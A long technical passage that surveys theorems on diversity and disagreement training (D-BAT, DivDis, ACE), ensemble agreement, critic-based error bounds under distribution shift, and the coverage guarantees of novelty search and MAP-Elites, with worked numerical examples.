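Two models, the usual number in experiments, can't guarantee that either does better than a coin toss. Suppose they agree on *a* of the *n* inputs. Some admissible labelling contradicts both models on those *a* inputs and matches each of them on half of the rest. Each model then makes *a* + (*n* − *a*)/2 errors, which is at least *n*/2, up to rounding. D-BAT's worst-case bound is uninformative for the same reason. The admissible hypothesis furthest from the first model gives the opposite label on every input, so the bound on that model's target error is 100%.

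A narrower class leaves fewer labellings. The standard measure of a class's flexibility is its VC dimension (for Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number d of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in a plane in all eight ways, as long as the points aren't in a row, but no four points in all sixteen, so lines have d = 3. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a basic result of learning theory, a class of VC dimension d can give n inputs at most

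C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

different labellings. For d = 3 and n = 100 this is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751. The lemma counts the whole class, so the part that fits the source data may be smaller, and for some classes the bound is loose (straight lines give at most 9,902 labellings). Restricting the class has removed all but a tiny fraction of the 10^30 labellings, but 166,751 is still far more than any ensemble has members.

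In a very narrow class, a few spread-out hypotheses can come close to every possible labelling. Suppose each rule is a cut-off on one measured quantity, with label 1 above it. A hundred inputs then have only 101 possible labellings, and five evenly spaced cut-offs come within ten errors of every one. Neural networks are at the other extreme. Benoit and colleagues note that deep networks can fit even random labels, and once the VC dimension d reaches the number of inputs n, the Sauer–Shelah bound on the number of labellings is again 2^n.

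These counts assume that the designers could have intended any labelling. But they would not intend a random assignment of "cow" and "camel", so a search biased towards plausible rules may succeed with far fewer hypotheses. Theorems showing that a search recovers the intended concept add an assumption that provides this bias.

### Many varied hypotheses, none better than chance

Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues shows that a large, well-spread set of hypotheses can contain none that is even somewhat close to the intended concept. Let c be the intended labelling of n target inputs. The proposition states that there are 2n − 1 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs, and none agrees with c on more than half.

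The proof uses a construction from coding theory. A Hadamard matrix of order n is an n × n table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. Given such a matrix, the argument takes three steps:

1. Take the n rows and their n negatives, and read +1 as label 1 and −1 as label 0. This gives 2n labellings. A row and its own negative agree nowhere, and every other pair agrees on exactly half of the inputs.
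2. Pick one of these labellings and find the inputs on which it differs from c. Flip the labels of those inputs in all 2n labellings. Two labellings that agreed on an input still agree after both have flipped, so every pairwise agreement stays the same. The labelling picked at the start is now c.
3. Remove c. The remaining 2n − 1 labellings agree with c, and with each other, on at most half of the inputs.

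Since the class is unrestricted, each of these labellings belongs to some hypothesis that also fits the source data perfectly.

For four target inputs and the intended labelling 1111, the seven other hypotheses are 0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001 and 0110. Hypothesis 0000 gets every input wrong, and the other six get two right. Of the 21 pairs among these seven, 18 agree on exactly two inputs and three agree on none. For example, 1010 and 1100 agree on only the first and last inputs.

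A majority vote does even worse than the individual members. On each input, three of the seven hypotheses give label 1 and four give label 0, so the vote returns 0000. The same happens at every size, because the 2n labellings split evenly on each input, and removing c leaves a majority for the label opposite to c's.

No other set of seven hypotheses would have lower total agreement, either. Benoit and colleagues write the objective of these methods as the source loss plus the average agreement over all pairs of hypotheses. If agreement means matching final labels, an input adds least to the total when seven hypotheses split four to three, and these seven split that way on all four inputs. Training could therefore minimize the objective and still return a set with no member better than chance.

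Benoit and colleagues also apply the proposition to DivDis, but it applies less exactly there. DivDis penalises heads that reverse each other's labels, and its last term penalises the labelling 0000. Neither penalty applies in a smaller example. If the intended labelling of four inputs is 1100, two heads could have the labellings 1010 and 1001. Each head labels half of the inputs 1, and the two labellings are statistically independent, so both target terms are zero if the assumed label shares are equal. Yet each head gets only two of the four inputs right. A Hadamard matrix of order n yields n − 2 such heads for any intended labelling of n inputs that is half 1s.

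One more hypothesis would change the result only slightly. At most 2n labellings can pairwise agree on no more than half of the inputs, and any such set of 2n consists of n mutually perpendicular vectors of +1s and −1s together with their negatives. By Pythagoras's theorem, c can't be perpendicular to all of them, and the best member must be right on at least 1/2 + 1/(2√n) of the inputs. For 100 inputs, the best of 200 maximally varied hypotheses must therefore be at least 55% accurate.

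Proposition 2 proves that a bad set exists, but not that gradient descent would find one, and there is evidence that it usually finds something else. Benoit and colleagues measured how well a labelling suits a network by training two copies on it from different random starts and checking how often they agree on new inputs. The hypotheses that D-BAT and DivDis returned scored well on this measure, although the diversity term doesn't reward this. Benoit and colleagues conclude that when two hypotheses are enough in practice, the learning algorithm's bias must be a large part of the reason. In their image experiments, adding more hypotheses did not make up for a poorly suited network.

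### Where the construction exists

Benoit and colleagues do not restrict the number of target inputs in either the proposition or its proof in the appendix. But Hadamard matrices exist only for orders 1, 2 and multiples of 4, and the proposition is false for n = 3 inputs. If the intended labelling is 111, a hypothesis that labels at most half of the inputs correctly can have at most one 1, which leaves 000, 100, 010 and 001. Hypothesis 000 agrees with each of the others on two of the three inputs, which is more than half, so it can't be in a set with any of them. The set can therefore contain at most three hypotheses, but the proposition requires five.

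The old conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4 remains open. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) lists the 95 orders up to 10,000 for which nobody has found one. The smallest is 2,396. It was 668 until August 2026, when Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced matrices for all twelve open orders below 2,000.

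The missing condition barely weakens the argument. If n isn't a multiple of 4, one can build the set for the next multiple of 4 and delete the extra inputs, at most three. For 98 inputs, this gives 199 hypotheses. Any two of them agree on at most 50 inputs, or 51%, and each is correct on at most 50.

Benoit and colleagues also extend the result to q classes, where q is prime and the number of inputs, n, is a power of q. A set of qn − 1 hypotheses can then exist in which any two agree on at most 1/q of the inputs and none has an accuracy above 1/q. With three classes and nine inputs, the set has 26 hypotheses, each with at most three right answers.

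### When the designers meant AND

No designer would want most of the labellings in these constructions, but the two-feature example shows the same problem with ordinary rules. Suppose a factory press may start only if its guard is closed (A) and its operator has pushed the button (B), so the intended concept is A AND B. The source data again contain only 00 and 11.

If D-BAT's first model learns A, maximal disagreement yields B, and Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this step. For each rule that a third model could follow, the table counts its agreements with A and B on the disputed inputs:

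| Third model | Labels of 01 and 10 | Agreements with A | Agreements with B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A AND B | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A OR B | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total is the same for all four rules. D-BAT's logarithmic penalty also doesn't distinguish between equally confident rules, so the network's inductive bias determines which rule it learns. A network biased toward single features may learn A or B again.

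A fourth model then does best by reversing the third model's outputs on the disputed inputs, so the set includes AND only if the bias leads the third model to learn AND or OR. The outcome also depends on the starting point, because if the first model had learned OR, maximal disagreement would have produced AND immediately.

Summing agreement over pairs is part of the difficulty, because it doesn't penalise copies strongly enough. The sets {A, A, B, B} and {A, B, AND, OR} have the same total agreement, since both split two against two on each disputed input. They differ in mutual information, which totals 2 bits over the pairs in {A, A, B, B} and 1.37 bits over those in {A, B, AND, OR} when the target data contain all four inputs in equal numbers. With four heads, DivDis would therefore favour including AND, unless the heads lowered the mutual information by making uncertain predictions. With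 two heads, DivDis favours {A, B}, which omits AND, so the press could start with its guard open.

### Why agreement in an ensemble doesn't show that few hypotheses remain

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves two theorems that undermine one test of whether a set of hypotheses has covered everything that matters. The test is to train several networks in the ordinary way, from different random starts, and see whether they agree on target data. Wide disagreement is supposed to mean that many hypotheses remain, and close agreement that few do.

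One proof concerns networks that learn from many related tasks. In Young's example, every input in each task's training data is 0, and its label is a coin toss. A hidden bit J, fixed for each task, determines the label of input 1, apart from some noise, but input 1 never appears in that data. Both values of J therefore remain equally likely, no matter how many examples of input 0 there are. Networks that train across many such tasks to predict the label of input 1 all learn to predict 50%, the best available prediction, so they agree completely even though the data rule out neither value of J.

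The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The model class includes the best possible prediction given the data, and no other prediction achieves as low an average log loss.
- With enough training, networks converge to that prediction from almost any random start.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all the members are identical.

Under these assumptions, expected disagreement falls to zero for an ensemble of any size, whatever the true uncertainty is. Young checked this with ensembles of eight small networks, in a version where the label of input 1 differs from J 10% of the time. The true uncertainty about J's effect on the label stayed at 0.368 nats, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

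A classifier that trains once on a fixed collection of photographs is closer to the situation in Young's other theorem, which assumes a linear model with more weights than training examples, noiseless labels and a squared-error loss. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from random starting weights with standard deviation α. Gradient flow changes the weights only along directions that the training inputs span. In every other direction the weights keep their random starting values, and these leftovers are the only source of disagreement. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new input x is

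α² ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x that is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

The smallest example has two features, A and B. The model predicts w_A × A + w_B × B and is trained on the input 11 with label 1. It always predicts 0 on the input 00. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (1, 0), which is rule A, and (0, 1), which is rule B. On the input 10, rule A predicts 1 and rule B predicts 0. With α = 0.1, the ensemble's predictions on this input centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the members nearly agree and none is close to either rule. With α = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.71, although the data and the admissible set are the same.

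A Bayesian whose prior on the true weights has standard deviation τ would assign a variance of τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small depending on α. In a test with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 models matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Deep networks trained on one dataset with early stopping don't exactly satisfy either set of assumptions, and Young expects them to fall between the two cases. The theorems therefore don't predict how much a particular ensemble of image classifiers will disagree. But they show that the members of an ensemble can agree closely even when the admissible set is large, so close agreement doesn't justify stopping the search.

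## Proofs that recover the intended hypothesis under added assumptions

Pagliardini and colleagues prove a theorem for the case in which the intended concept is one of two features and the first model has learned the other. This case is easier than that of the factory press. The designers of the press wanted A AND B, and D-BAT could return the pair A and B without the conjunction. If they had wanted the press to respond to the button alone, the same two models would have included the intended concept.

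### Two features and a known first model

The source data again contain only 00, with label 0, and 11, with label 1. The theorem assumes that the first model has learned rule A exactly and is certain of every label. It also assumes that the unlabelled data contain only the two missing combinations, 01 and 10, in equal numbers. Under these assumptions, the second model that minimises the D-BAT objective is rule B.

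The proof is short because there are only four inputs. Fitting the source data fixes the second model's labels on 00 and 11. On the other two inputs, the average agreement penalty reduces to

½ [ −log p₂(1 | 01) − log p₂(0 | 10) ],

where p₂(1 | 01) is the probability that the second model gives to label 1 on input 01. This is zero only if the model labels 01 as 1 and 10 as 0, which makes it rule B.

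Each missing combination fixes one label, so the theorem needs both to appear in the unlabelled data. If the data contained 01 but not 10, rules B and OR would satisfy the objective equally well. The theorem also depends on what the first model learned. If that model had mixed the two features and gave each label 50% on both disputed inputs, the sum inside D-BAT's logarithm would be one half whatever the second model predicted, so the penalty would not favour either label.

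The mix rate in the theorem is 1, but this example also works with a lower one. If 00 and 11 are added to the unlabelled data, so that all four inputs are equally common, and the penalty has a weight of 1, the second model's best probability for the correct label on 11 falls from 1 to 2/3. Its final labels are still those of rule B, because it chooses each label separately. A linear classifier can't do that, because moving its boundary changes the labels of many inputs at once.

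### A boundary that rotates with the mix rate

Benoit and colleagues study linear classifiers on a square centred on the origin. Each hypothesis is a straight line through the centre, together with a choice of which side gets label 1. The intended rule gives label 1 to the right half of the square, and the shortcut gives label 1 to the bottom half. All the source examples lie in the top-left quadrant, which both rules label 0, or the bottom-right quadrant, which both label 1. The rules disagree in the other two quadrants.

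Their Proposition 1 describes the second model, assuming that the first learns the shortcut. It compares D-BAT with sequential DivDis, a version of DivDis that trains one hypothesis after another, so that the two methods differ only in their losses. D-BAT favours a second model that reverses all of the shortcut's labels on the unlabelled points, while DivDis favours one whose labels are independent of the shortcut's, which here means that they agree on half of the points.

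One can picture the result by turning the shortcut's horizontal line anticlockwise about the centre, along with its label-1 side. After 45 degrees, the line is a diagonal from bottom left to top right, with label 1 below it. After 90 degrees, it is vertical, with label 1 on the right, which is the intended rule. After 180 degrees, it is horizontal again but with label 1 on top, so the rule is the exact reverse of the shortcut.

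At a mix rate of 1, every unlabelled point lies in one of the two disputed quadrants. D-BAT must reverse all of the shortcut's labels there, so its line turns 90 degrees to the intended rule. Sequential DivDis needs to reverse only half of them, so its line stops at the diagonal and mislabels a quarter of the whole square.

At a mix rate of 0.5, the unlabelled points are split evenly between disputed and undisputed quadrants. A vertical and a horizontal line agree on exactly half of the square, so sequential DivDis now finds the intended rule. D-BAT rotates its line the full 180 degrees, and the resulting rule is right on only half of the square.

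For mix rates in between, we can picture the unlabelled points in the upper half as filling a wedge, spread evenly by angle, with a matching wedge in the lower half. The upper wedge starts at the right-hand end of the horizontal axis and extends anticlockwise, spanning 90 degrees at a mix rate of 1 and 180 degrees at 0.5. D-BAT's line follows the far edge of the wedge, and sequential DivDis's line runs through its middle. At a mix rate of 0.75 the wedge spans 120 degrees, so D-BAT's line is 30 degrees past the intended line and sequential DivDis's is 30 degrees short of it. Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points and saw the rotation that the proposition predicts.

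D-BAT's failure at 0.5 depends on how strictly the second model has to fit the source data. The shortcut labels every source example correctly, so its exact reverse gets every one wrong. D-BAT can learn that reverse only if the agreement penalty outweighs the source loss. A model that had to fit the source data perfectly could turn its line by at most 90 degrees. Disagreement within that range is greatest at 90 degrees, so strict D-BAT training would find the intended rule at any mix rate above zero.

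That success would come from the geometry of the example, where the intended rule is the admissible rule furthest from the shortcut. If the designers had intended the diagonal rule, strict D-BAT training would have missed it.

### When the intended pair has the lowest loss

ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues compare the three methods by asking when each loss is "proper", meaning that the intended set of concepts attains the lowest possible loss. Their proofs cover two concepts that agree on all source data.

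The D-BAT loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1. If two confident concepts agree on even one unlabelled input, the penalty on that input is infinite. The DivDis loss is proper only when the two concepts are statistically independent on the target data, which requires a mix rate of

r* = P(C₁ = 0) P(C₂ = 1) + P(C₁ = 1) P(C₂ = 0).

The required value is 0.5 when each concept gives its two labels equally often, but uneven labels can change it. One dataset that Daniels and colleagues use contains celebrity photographs, with blond hair and gender as the two concepts. On this dataset, the condition holds almost exactly at a mix rate of 0.75, but at a mix rate of 0.5 the required value is 0.59.

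The ACE loss is proper exactly when the user's assumed share of inputs for each disagreement group is no larger than the true share. Suppose that 1,000 target photographs include 60 cows in deserts and 60 camels on grass. If the user assumes 5% for each group, ACE selects 50 photographs for each. The intended pair, the animal rule and the background rule, identifies all 60 members of each group with certainty, so every selected photograph belongs to its group and the loss is zero, its minimum. If the user assumes 7%, ACE has to select 70 for each group, and at least ten of those don't belong, which raises the intended pair's loss above zero.

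A correct bound on the overall mix rate isn't enough for this result. In the celebrity photographs, the concepts disagree on half of the target data, with one group making up 49% of the data and the other 1%. Splitting an overall bound of 0.1 equally gives each group a bound of 5%, which violates the condition for the smaller group. On this dataset, Daniels and colleagues used the variant of ACE that ranks both groups together, but their proof is about separate bounds.

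Even when the condition holds, a proper loss doesn't single out the intended pair, because other pairs may reach the same minimum. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training is trivially proper in this sense, because every pair of admissible hypotheses, including the intended pair, has the lowest possible source loss.

ACE rules out some pairs of hypotheses, but others can still tie. If the animal, the background and the brightness of a photograph all predict the source labels, and the target data contain all eight combinations equally often, then any two of these features disagree on half of the target inputs, a quarter in each direction. If the user sets the lower bound for each direction at 25% or less, ACE's loss is zero for all three pairs of features, including the pair that omits the animal. Lowering the bound makes it more likely to be valid but allows more ties, and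 at a bound of zero ACE is the same as ordinary training.

None of the three losses is strictly proper, which would require the intended set to have a lower loss than any other set. At a mix rate of 1, for example, D-BAT's loss is equally low for {A, B} and {AND, OR}. The proofs also assume a complete search for the minimum, which gradient descent doesn't perform.

### Labels that separate a finite list of candidates

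Labels from target conditions can break these ties. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem for a finite class of M hypotheses that includes the intended concept. The learner receives n labelled inputs, drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible input positive probability.

For each pair of hypotheses, the disagreement set consists of the inputs on which their labels differ. If the sample contains at least one input from every disagreement set, then each wrong hypothesis contradicts at least one label, and only the intended concept survives. Let q be the probability of the least likely disagreement set. The chance that the sample misses any of the sets is at most

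M(M − 1)(1 − q)^n,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

For the four rules on two features, with all four inputs equally likely, q is 1/4, and this bound guarantees a 95% chance of success after 20 labels. For the 1,073,741,824 rules on five features, q is 1/32, and about 1,400 labels are enough. The number of candidates has a small effect because the required number of labels grows only with its logarithm. The rarity of the distinguishing inputs matters much more. If two of the four rules differ only on an input that appears once in 10,000 draws, the bound rises to about 55,000 labels.

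The theorem assumes that every input has nonzero probability, which excludes complete correlation. Source data that contain only 00 and 11 include no inputs on which A and B disagree. The theorem is therefore most useful for the selection step, where the candidates are the generated hypotheses and the labels come from target data.

The list must still include the intended concept. If the list is {A, B} and the designers meant AND, 01 is in the only disagreement set, so its label rules out B and leaves A, which is wrong about 10.

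Yang and colleagues also prove that an infinite variety of training inputs can't replace this coverage. Given any three hypotheses over an infinite set of inputs with two possible labels, at least two of the hypotheses must agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If all the training examples come from those inputs, the two hypotheses produce identical training data. Any learner then returns the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them wherever they differ.

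The same argument gives a "no free lunch" theorem. For any class of more than two hypotheses over infinitely many inputs, and any number of training examples, there is a choice of training inputs for which no learner can identify every possible target. The theorem excludes classes of two because they can consist of a rule and its exact reverse, which differ on every input, so a single label separates them. Yang and colleagues also prove a version for approximate recovery, so allowing a small error doesn't remove the problem.

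Guarantees are possible when a theorem assumes both a particular hypothesis class and the order in which inputs become available. Yang and colleagues cite a result about finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. If an automaton has at most s states, the labels of all strings up to length 2s − 2 determine its answer on every longer string. For five states and a two-symbol alphabet, that is 510 labelled strings. The bound depends on seeing short strings first. In another order, the strings needed to tell two automata apart could appear arbitrarily late.

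A learner can also find the intended rule without ruling out the alternatives. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs, and the candidates are the rule that labels every input 0 and, for each input, a rule that labels only that input 1. If the all-zero rule is the intended one, a learner that prefers it finds it immediately. But after any finite number of labels, infinitely many other candidates still fit, so the learner is right because of its preference, and no finite amount of data can confirm its answer.

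### Bounding a classifier's error with a critic

It may be possible to bound a classifier's error on target data without target labels. If the bound is at most δ, any set of hypotheses that includes the classifier contains one within δ of the intended concept. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) derive such a bound in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* by training a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data.

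They define the disagreement discrepancy between two hypotheses as

Δ(h, h′) = L_T(h, h′) − L_S(h, h′),

the share of target inputs on which they disagree minus the share of source inputs on which they do. If c is the intended concept, the definition immediately gives

L_T(h, c) = L_S(h, c) + Δ(h, c).

The last term is unknown because it depends on the target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic h′ has at least as large a discrepancy with the classifier as the intended concept does, so that Δ(h, c) ≤ Δ(h, h′). They can then replace the unknown term with one that they can measure. With probability at least 1 − η over the samples,

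L_T(h, c) ≤ L̂_S(h, c) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) log(1/η) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

where the hats mark measured values and n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples.

Suppose a classifier has 5% source error, and its critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. With 10,000 source examples, 10,000 target examples and η = 0.01, the sampling term is 0.034, so the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.28 + 0.034, or about 36%.

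The critic doesn't have to resemble the intended concept. In the two-feature example, let the classifier be A, the critic B and the intended concept AND, with the four inputs equally common in the target data. A disagrees with AND on a quarter of the target inputs and with B on half of them. The bound holds, since 0.25 is less than 0.5, but neither the classifier nor the critic is AND.

Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms. The assumption's plausibility depends on the class of critics. With unrestricted critics, the bound can approach 100%, like D-BAT's worst-case bound. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only critics that are linear functions of the classifier's internal features or of its outputs.

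This restriction makes the bound informative but can also make it wrong. If a network's features encode only the background and nothing about the animal, no linear function of them can express the animal rule, and perhaps none disagrees with the classifier as much as that rule does. The bound held in almost every test that Rosenfeld and Garg ran, including cases where accuracy fell by as much as 70%, and the few violations involved one type of learned representation. These results are good evidence that the assumption holds on similar tasks, but they don't prove that it will hold for a new shift.

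When source and target data overlap, the objective rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing with the classifier on the shared inputs. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, find that this conflict makes training unstable and the critic more pessimistic than necessary. They train another network to tell source inputs from target inputs, and give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs.

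Mishra and Liu's bound also assumes that, inside the overlap, the classifier errs no more often on target data than on source data. For a given critic, the new bound is no tighter in theory, but the new training objective tends to find a critic that makes the bound smaller. Mishra and Liu also derive a general version for cases where the correct labelling rule changes between source and target. That version adds the combined source and target error of the best single hypothesis, which nobody can compute without target labels, so in practice they assume the rule stays the same.

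### Losses that miss the largest disagreement

Gradient descent can't maximise the discrepancy directly, because a count of disagreements changes in jumps. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if minimising it also maximises the true discrepancy, given unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two common surrogates are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes. One is the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg use, and the other comes from Ginsberg and colleagues' work on detecting harmful shifts.

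The failure occurs on inputs that are more common in the target data than in the source data, but not by a large enough factor. Let ρ be an input's source probability divided by its target probability. Disagreeing with the classifier on that input raises the discrepancy whenever ρ is below 1. With K classes, however, a critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate disagrees only when ρ is below K/(2K − 2), which is 0.75 for three classes and 0.56 for ten. For Ginsberg and colleagues' surrogate, the threshold is 1/(K − 1), or 0.5 for three classes and 0.11 for ten. When ρ is between the threshold and 1, the critic agrees with the classifier even though disagreeing would raise the discrepancy. With two classes, both thresholds equal 1, so this failure does not occur.

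A critic that misses some disagreement gives a discrepancy that is too low, and the error bound then looks tighter than it should. As a repair, Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss

−log(1 − p),

where p is the critic's probability for the classifier's label. The older losses also influence how the critic spreads the remaining probability over the other classes, and this one doesn't.

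Marchant and colleagues present a proof that the repaired surrogate is Bayes consistent for any number of classes, but the result seems to need one more condition. With three classes and an input with ρ = 0.9, the surrogate is minimized when the critic gives the classifier's label probability p = 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, however it divides the other 53%. If it divides the rest equally, the other two classes get about 26% each, and the classifier's label is still the most probable. Under the paper's definition, the critic then agrees with the classifier, even though disagreeing would raise the discrepancy. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below one half would fix this.

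The new loss nevertheless worked better in experiments. It reached the largest discrepancy of the surrogates compared in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Its error bounds were also more reliable, but when the user asked for a very small failure probability, the bounds from both losses failed more often than that.

These results don't affect the two-class theorems about D-BAT. With more than two classes, D-BAT's penalty reduces to the repaired formula if the first model is certain of its label and the method groups all the other classes together. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this grouping, among others.

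### What each theorem assumes

| Result | Hypothesis class | Unlabelled data | Optimizer | Can users check this without target labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT recovers the second feature | Any rule on two binary features; the intended concept is the feature that the first model ignores | Both missing combinations and nothing else | First model learns one feature exactly; second reaches the minimum | They can check the data and the first model if they can measure both features, but not which rule the designers meant |
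| D-BAT recovers the vertical boundary | Lines through the centre of a square | Mix rate of 1 | First model learns the shortcut; second reaches the minimum | No, because the mix rate depends on the intended rule |
| Sequential DivDis recovers the vertical boundary | Lines through the centre of a square | Mix rate of 0.5 | First model learns the shortcut; second reaches the minimum | No, for the same reason |
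| The intended pair attains ACE's minimum loss | Two concepts that fit all source data | Each group's true share is at least the assumed share | Complete search, and ties remain possible | Only indirectly, from changes in validation loss |
| A labelled sample identifies the target | A finite list that includes the intended concept | None needed; labelled inputs must reach every disagreement set | Learner returns a hypothesis that fits every label | They can measure the disagreement sets, but not whether the list includes the intended concept |
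| A critic bounds target error | Some critic disagrees with the classifier at least as much as the intended concept does | A random sample of target inputs | Training finds such a critic | Only indirectly; the assumption is nearly equivalent to the bound |

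## Proofs about novelty search and quality-diversity search

The theorems on disagreement training concern which hypotheses have the lowest loss. Researchers analysing novelty search and MAP-Elites have mostly studied how much of descriptor space a search reaches, and how quickly. Their results are relevant to containment only if a search that reaches the right part of that space also finds the intended solution there and keeps it.

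### Whether novelty search samples behaviours uniformly

To find a robot behaviour, such as stopping in the far corner of a maze, a search has to change the controller's parameters, run the robot and record where it stops, because it can't choose the behaviour directly. *Novelty search* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) argues that novelty search largely overcomes this limitation, because in the long run it behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space.

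In the model, a function φ maps parameters to behaviours, and selection for novelty sends the population to sparse regions of behaviour space. As these regions fill up, they lose their novelty and the population moves on, so the density evens out over many generations. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, tested part of this mechanism in a simulated maze and with a simulated robot arm. They first ran the search, then replaced its population with random solutions and froze the reference set of earlier solutions used to measure novelty. The new population's offspring kept covering the space poorly and unevenly. In control runs, where the reference set kept changing, the offspring soon spread out again.

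This is a model with some experimental support, not a theorem. The 2019 paper asserts the uniform behaviour and checks that it is consistent with one classic experiment. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) treats the result as shown, while *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) more accurately calls it a hypothesis.

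The model can apply only to reachable behaviours, meaning those that some parameter setting produces and that mutation can lead to. Doncieux and colleagues measure reachability as the share of grid cells that offspring reach, and uniformity as how evenly the offspring are spread over those cells. The uniformity measure ignores empty cells, so a search confined to a tenth of the space can still score perfectly on it. Even perfectly uniform sampling of the reachable space does not show that the intended behaviour is in that space.

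The argument also needs small changes in parameters to cause small changes in behaviour. *Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares novelty search with motion-planning algorithms, which look for a path from one position to another. Some of those algorithms are certain to find a path eventually if one exists, but the proof assumes that the system is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Neural-network controllers often respond much more abruptly to a mutation. Novelty search can also produce the intended solution and then lose it. In the version the paper describes, about a tenth of each generation's offspring are chosen at random to enter the archive, and the rest are discarded unless they are selected for the next generation.

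The measure of distance also matters. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) studied behaviours that lie along a spiral. They measured distance either straight across the plane or along the curve. They parameterised solutions either by angle, so that the same mutation moves a solution farther on the outer turns, or by length along the curve, so that it moves a solution equally far everywhere. In 20 runs of each combination without an archive, the search covered the whole spiral only when both the distance and the parameter followed the curve. An unlimited archive corrected both distortions by eventually driving the population back towards the centre. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 solutions failed, and covering this one-dimensional space reliably took more than 1,000.

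Uniform coverage isn't possible in an unbounded space. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, ran a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space and found that the archive kept accepting new points after its coverage had stopped improving. Wiegand describes the goal for the archive as an ε-net, a set that has a member within ε of every point in the space and whose members are well apart. The first condition is the covering radius from the counting argument, so an ε-net is the right property to ask about. The measurements are less convincing, because they estimate how tightly the archive packs its points from the largest distance between members, while the definition depends on the smallest.

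Suppose the uniform model did hold, and the intended behaviour lies in a region that makes up a share s of the reachable space. Then N independent draws all miss the region with probability (1 − s)^N. If the region is a thousandth of the space, 3,000 draws all miss it with probability 5%, which would be a useful guarantee for a robot's final position. But if the descriptor is a classifier's labels on 100 photographs, one uniform draw lands within ten errors of the intended labelling with probability 1.5 × 10^−17. Uniform sampling of labellings would also remove the helpful preference for simple rules.

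### How long it takes to fill the cells

Runtime analysis gives firmer results by bounding the expected number of solutions an algorithm evaluates before some event occurs. Bossek and Sudholt study MAP-Elites on strings of n bits, with the number of ones as the descriptor, so there are n + 1 cells. At each step, the algorithm picks a stored string at random and flips each of its bits with probability c/n, for a constant c.

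They prove that the expected time to fill every cell is O(n² log n), which means that it grows no faster than a constant times n² log n. This holds for every quality function. The argument follows the search from one cell to the next:

1. Suppose the archive holds a string with j ones. A step picks it as the parent with probability at least 1/(n + 1).
2. Flipping one of its ones and nothing else gives a string with j − 1 ones. For c = 1, this happens with probability of at least j/(en), where e is about 2.718.
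3. The expected wait for the next lower cell is therefore at most about en²/j. Adding the waits for j = n down to 1 gives n² times a sum that grows like log n, and the same reasoning covers the cells above the starting point.

For 20 bits and a mutation rate of 1/20, the sum is at most about 8,000 steps, although there are over a million strings. The bound does not depend on quality because an empty cell accepts any string, and any string with j ones can be the parent.

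No comparable bound exists for finding the best string in every cell. Suppose one randomly placed string in the middle cell is excellent and all the others there tie, so their quality doesn't help locate it. For 20 bits, any search must test at least 92,000 strings on average to find it. For n bits, the middle cell holds on the order of 2^n/√n strings, so Bossek and Sudholt conclude that optimal coverage can take exponential time. For 100 bits, their argument gives an upper bound of about 280,000 steps for filling all the cells, while the middle cell contains about 10^29 strings.

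Filling the cells finds the best string when the descriptor matches the problem. If quality depends only on the number of ones, every string in a cell is equally good. If flipping any zero to a one always raises quality, the best string is all ones, and it has a cell to itself. Bossek and Sudholt point out that the proof for the first case fails if the meanings of 0 and 1 are swapped at some positions.

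Coarser cells can make the search much slower. If quality is the number of ones and the 21 cells are merged into three, for 0–6, 7–13 and 14–20 ones, the middle cell soon holds a string with 13 ones, the highest quality it can hold. Filling the bottom cell from there requires a single mutation that turns off at least seven ones. Such a mutation takes about 2.8 million steps on average to occur, more than twice the number of possible strings.

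### Cells as stepping stones

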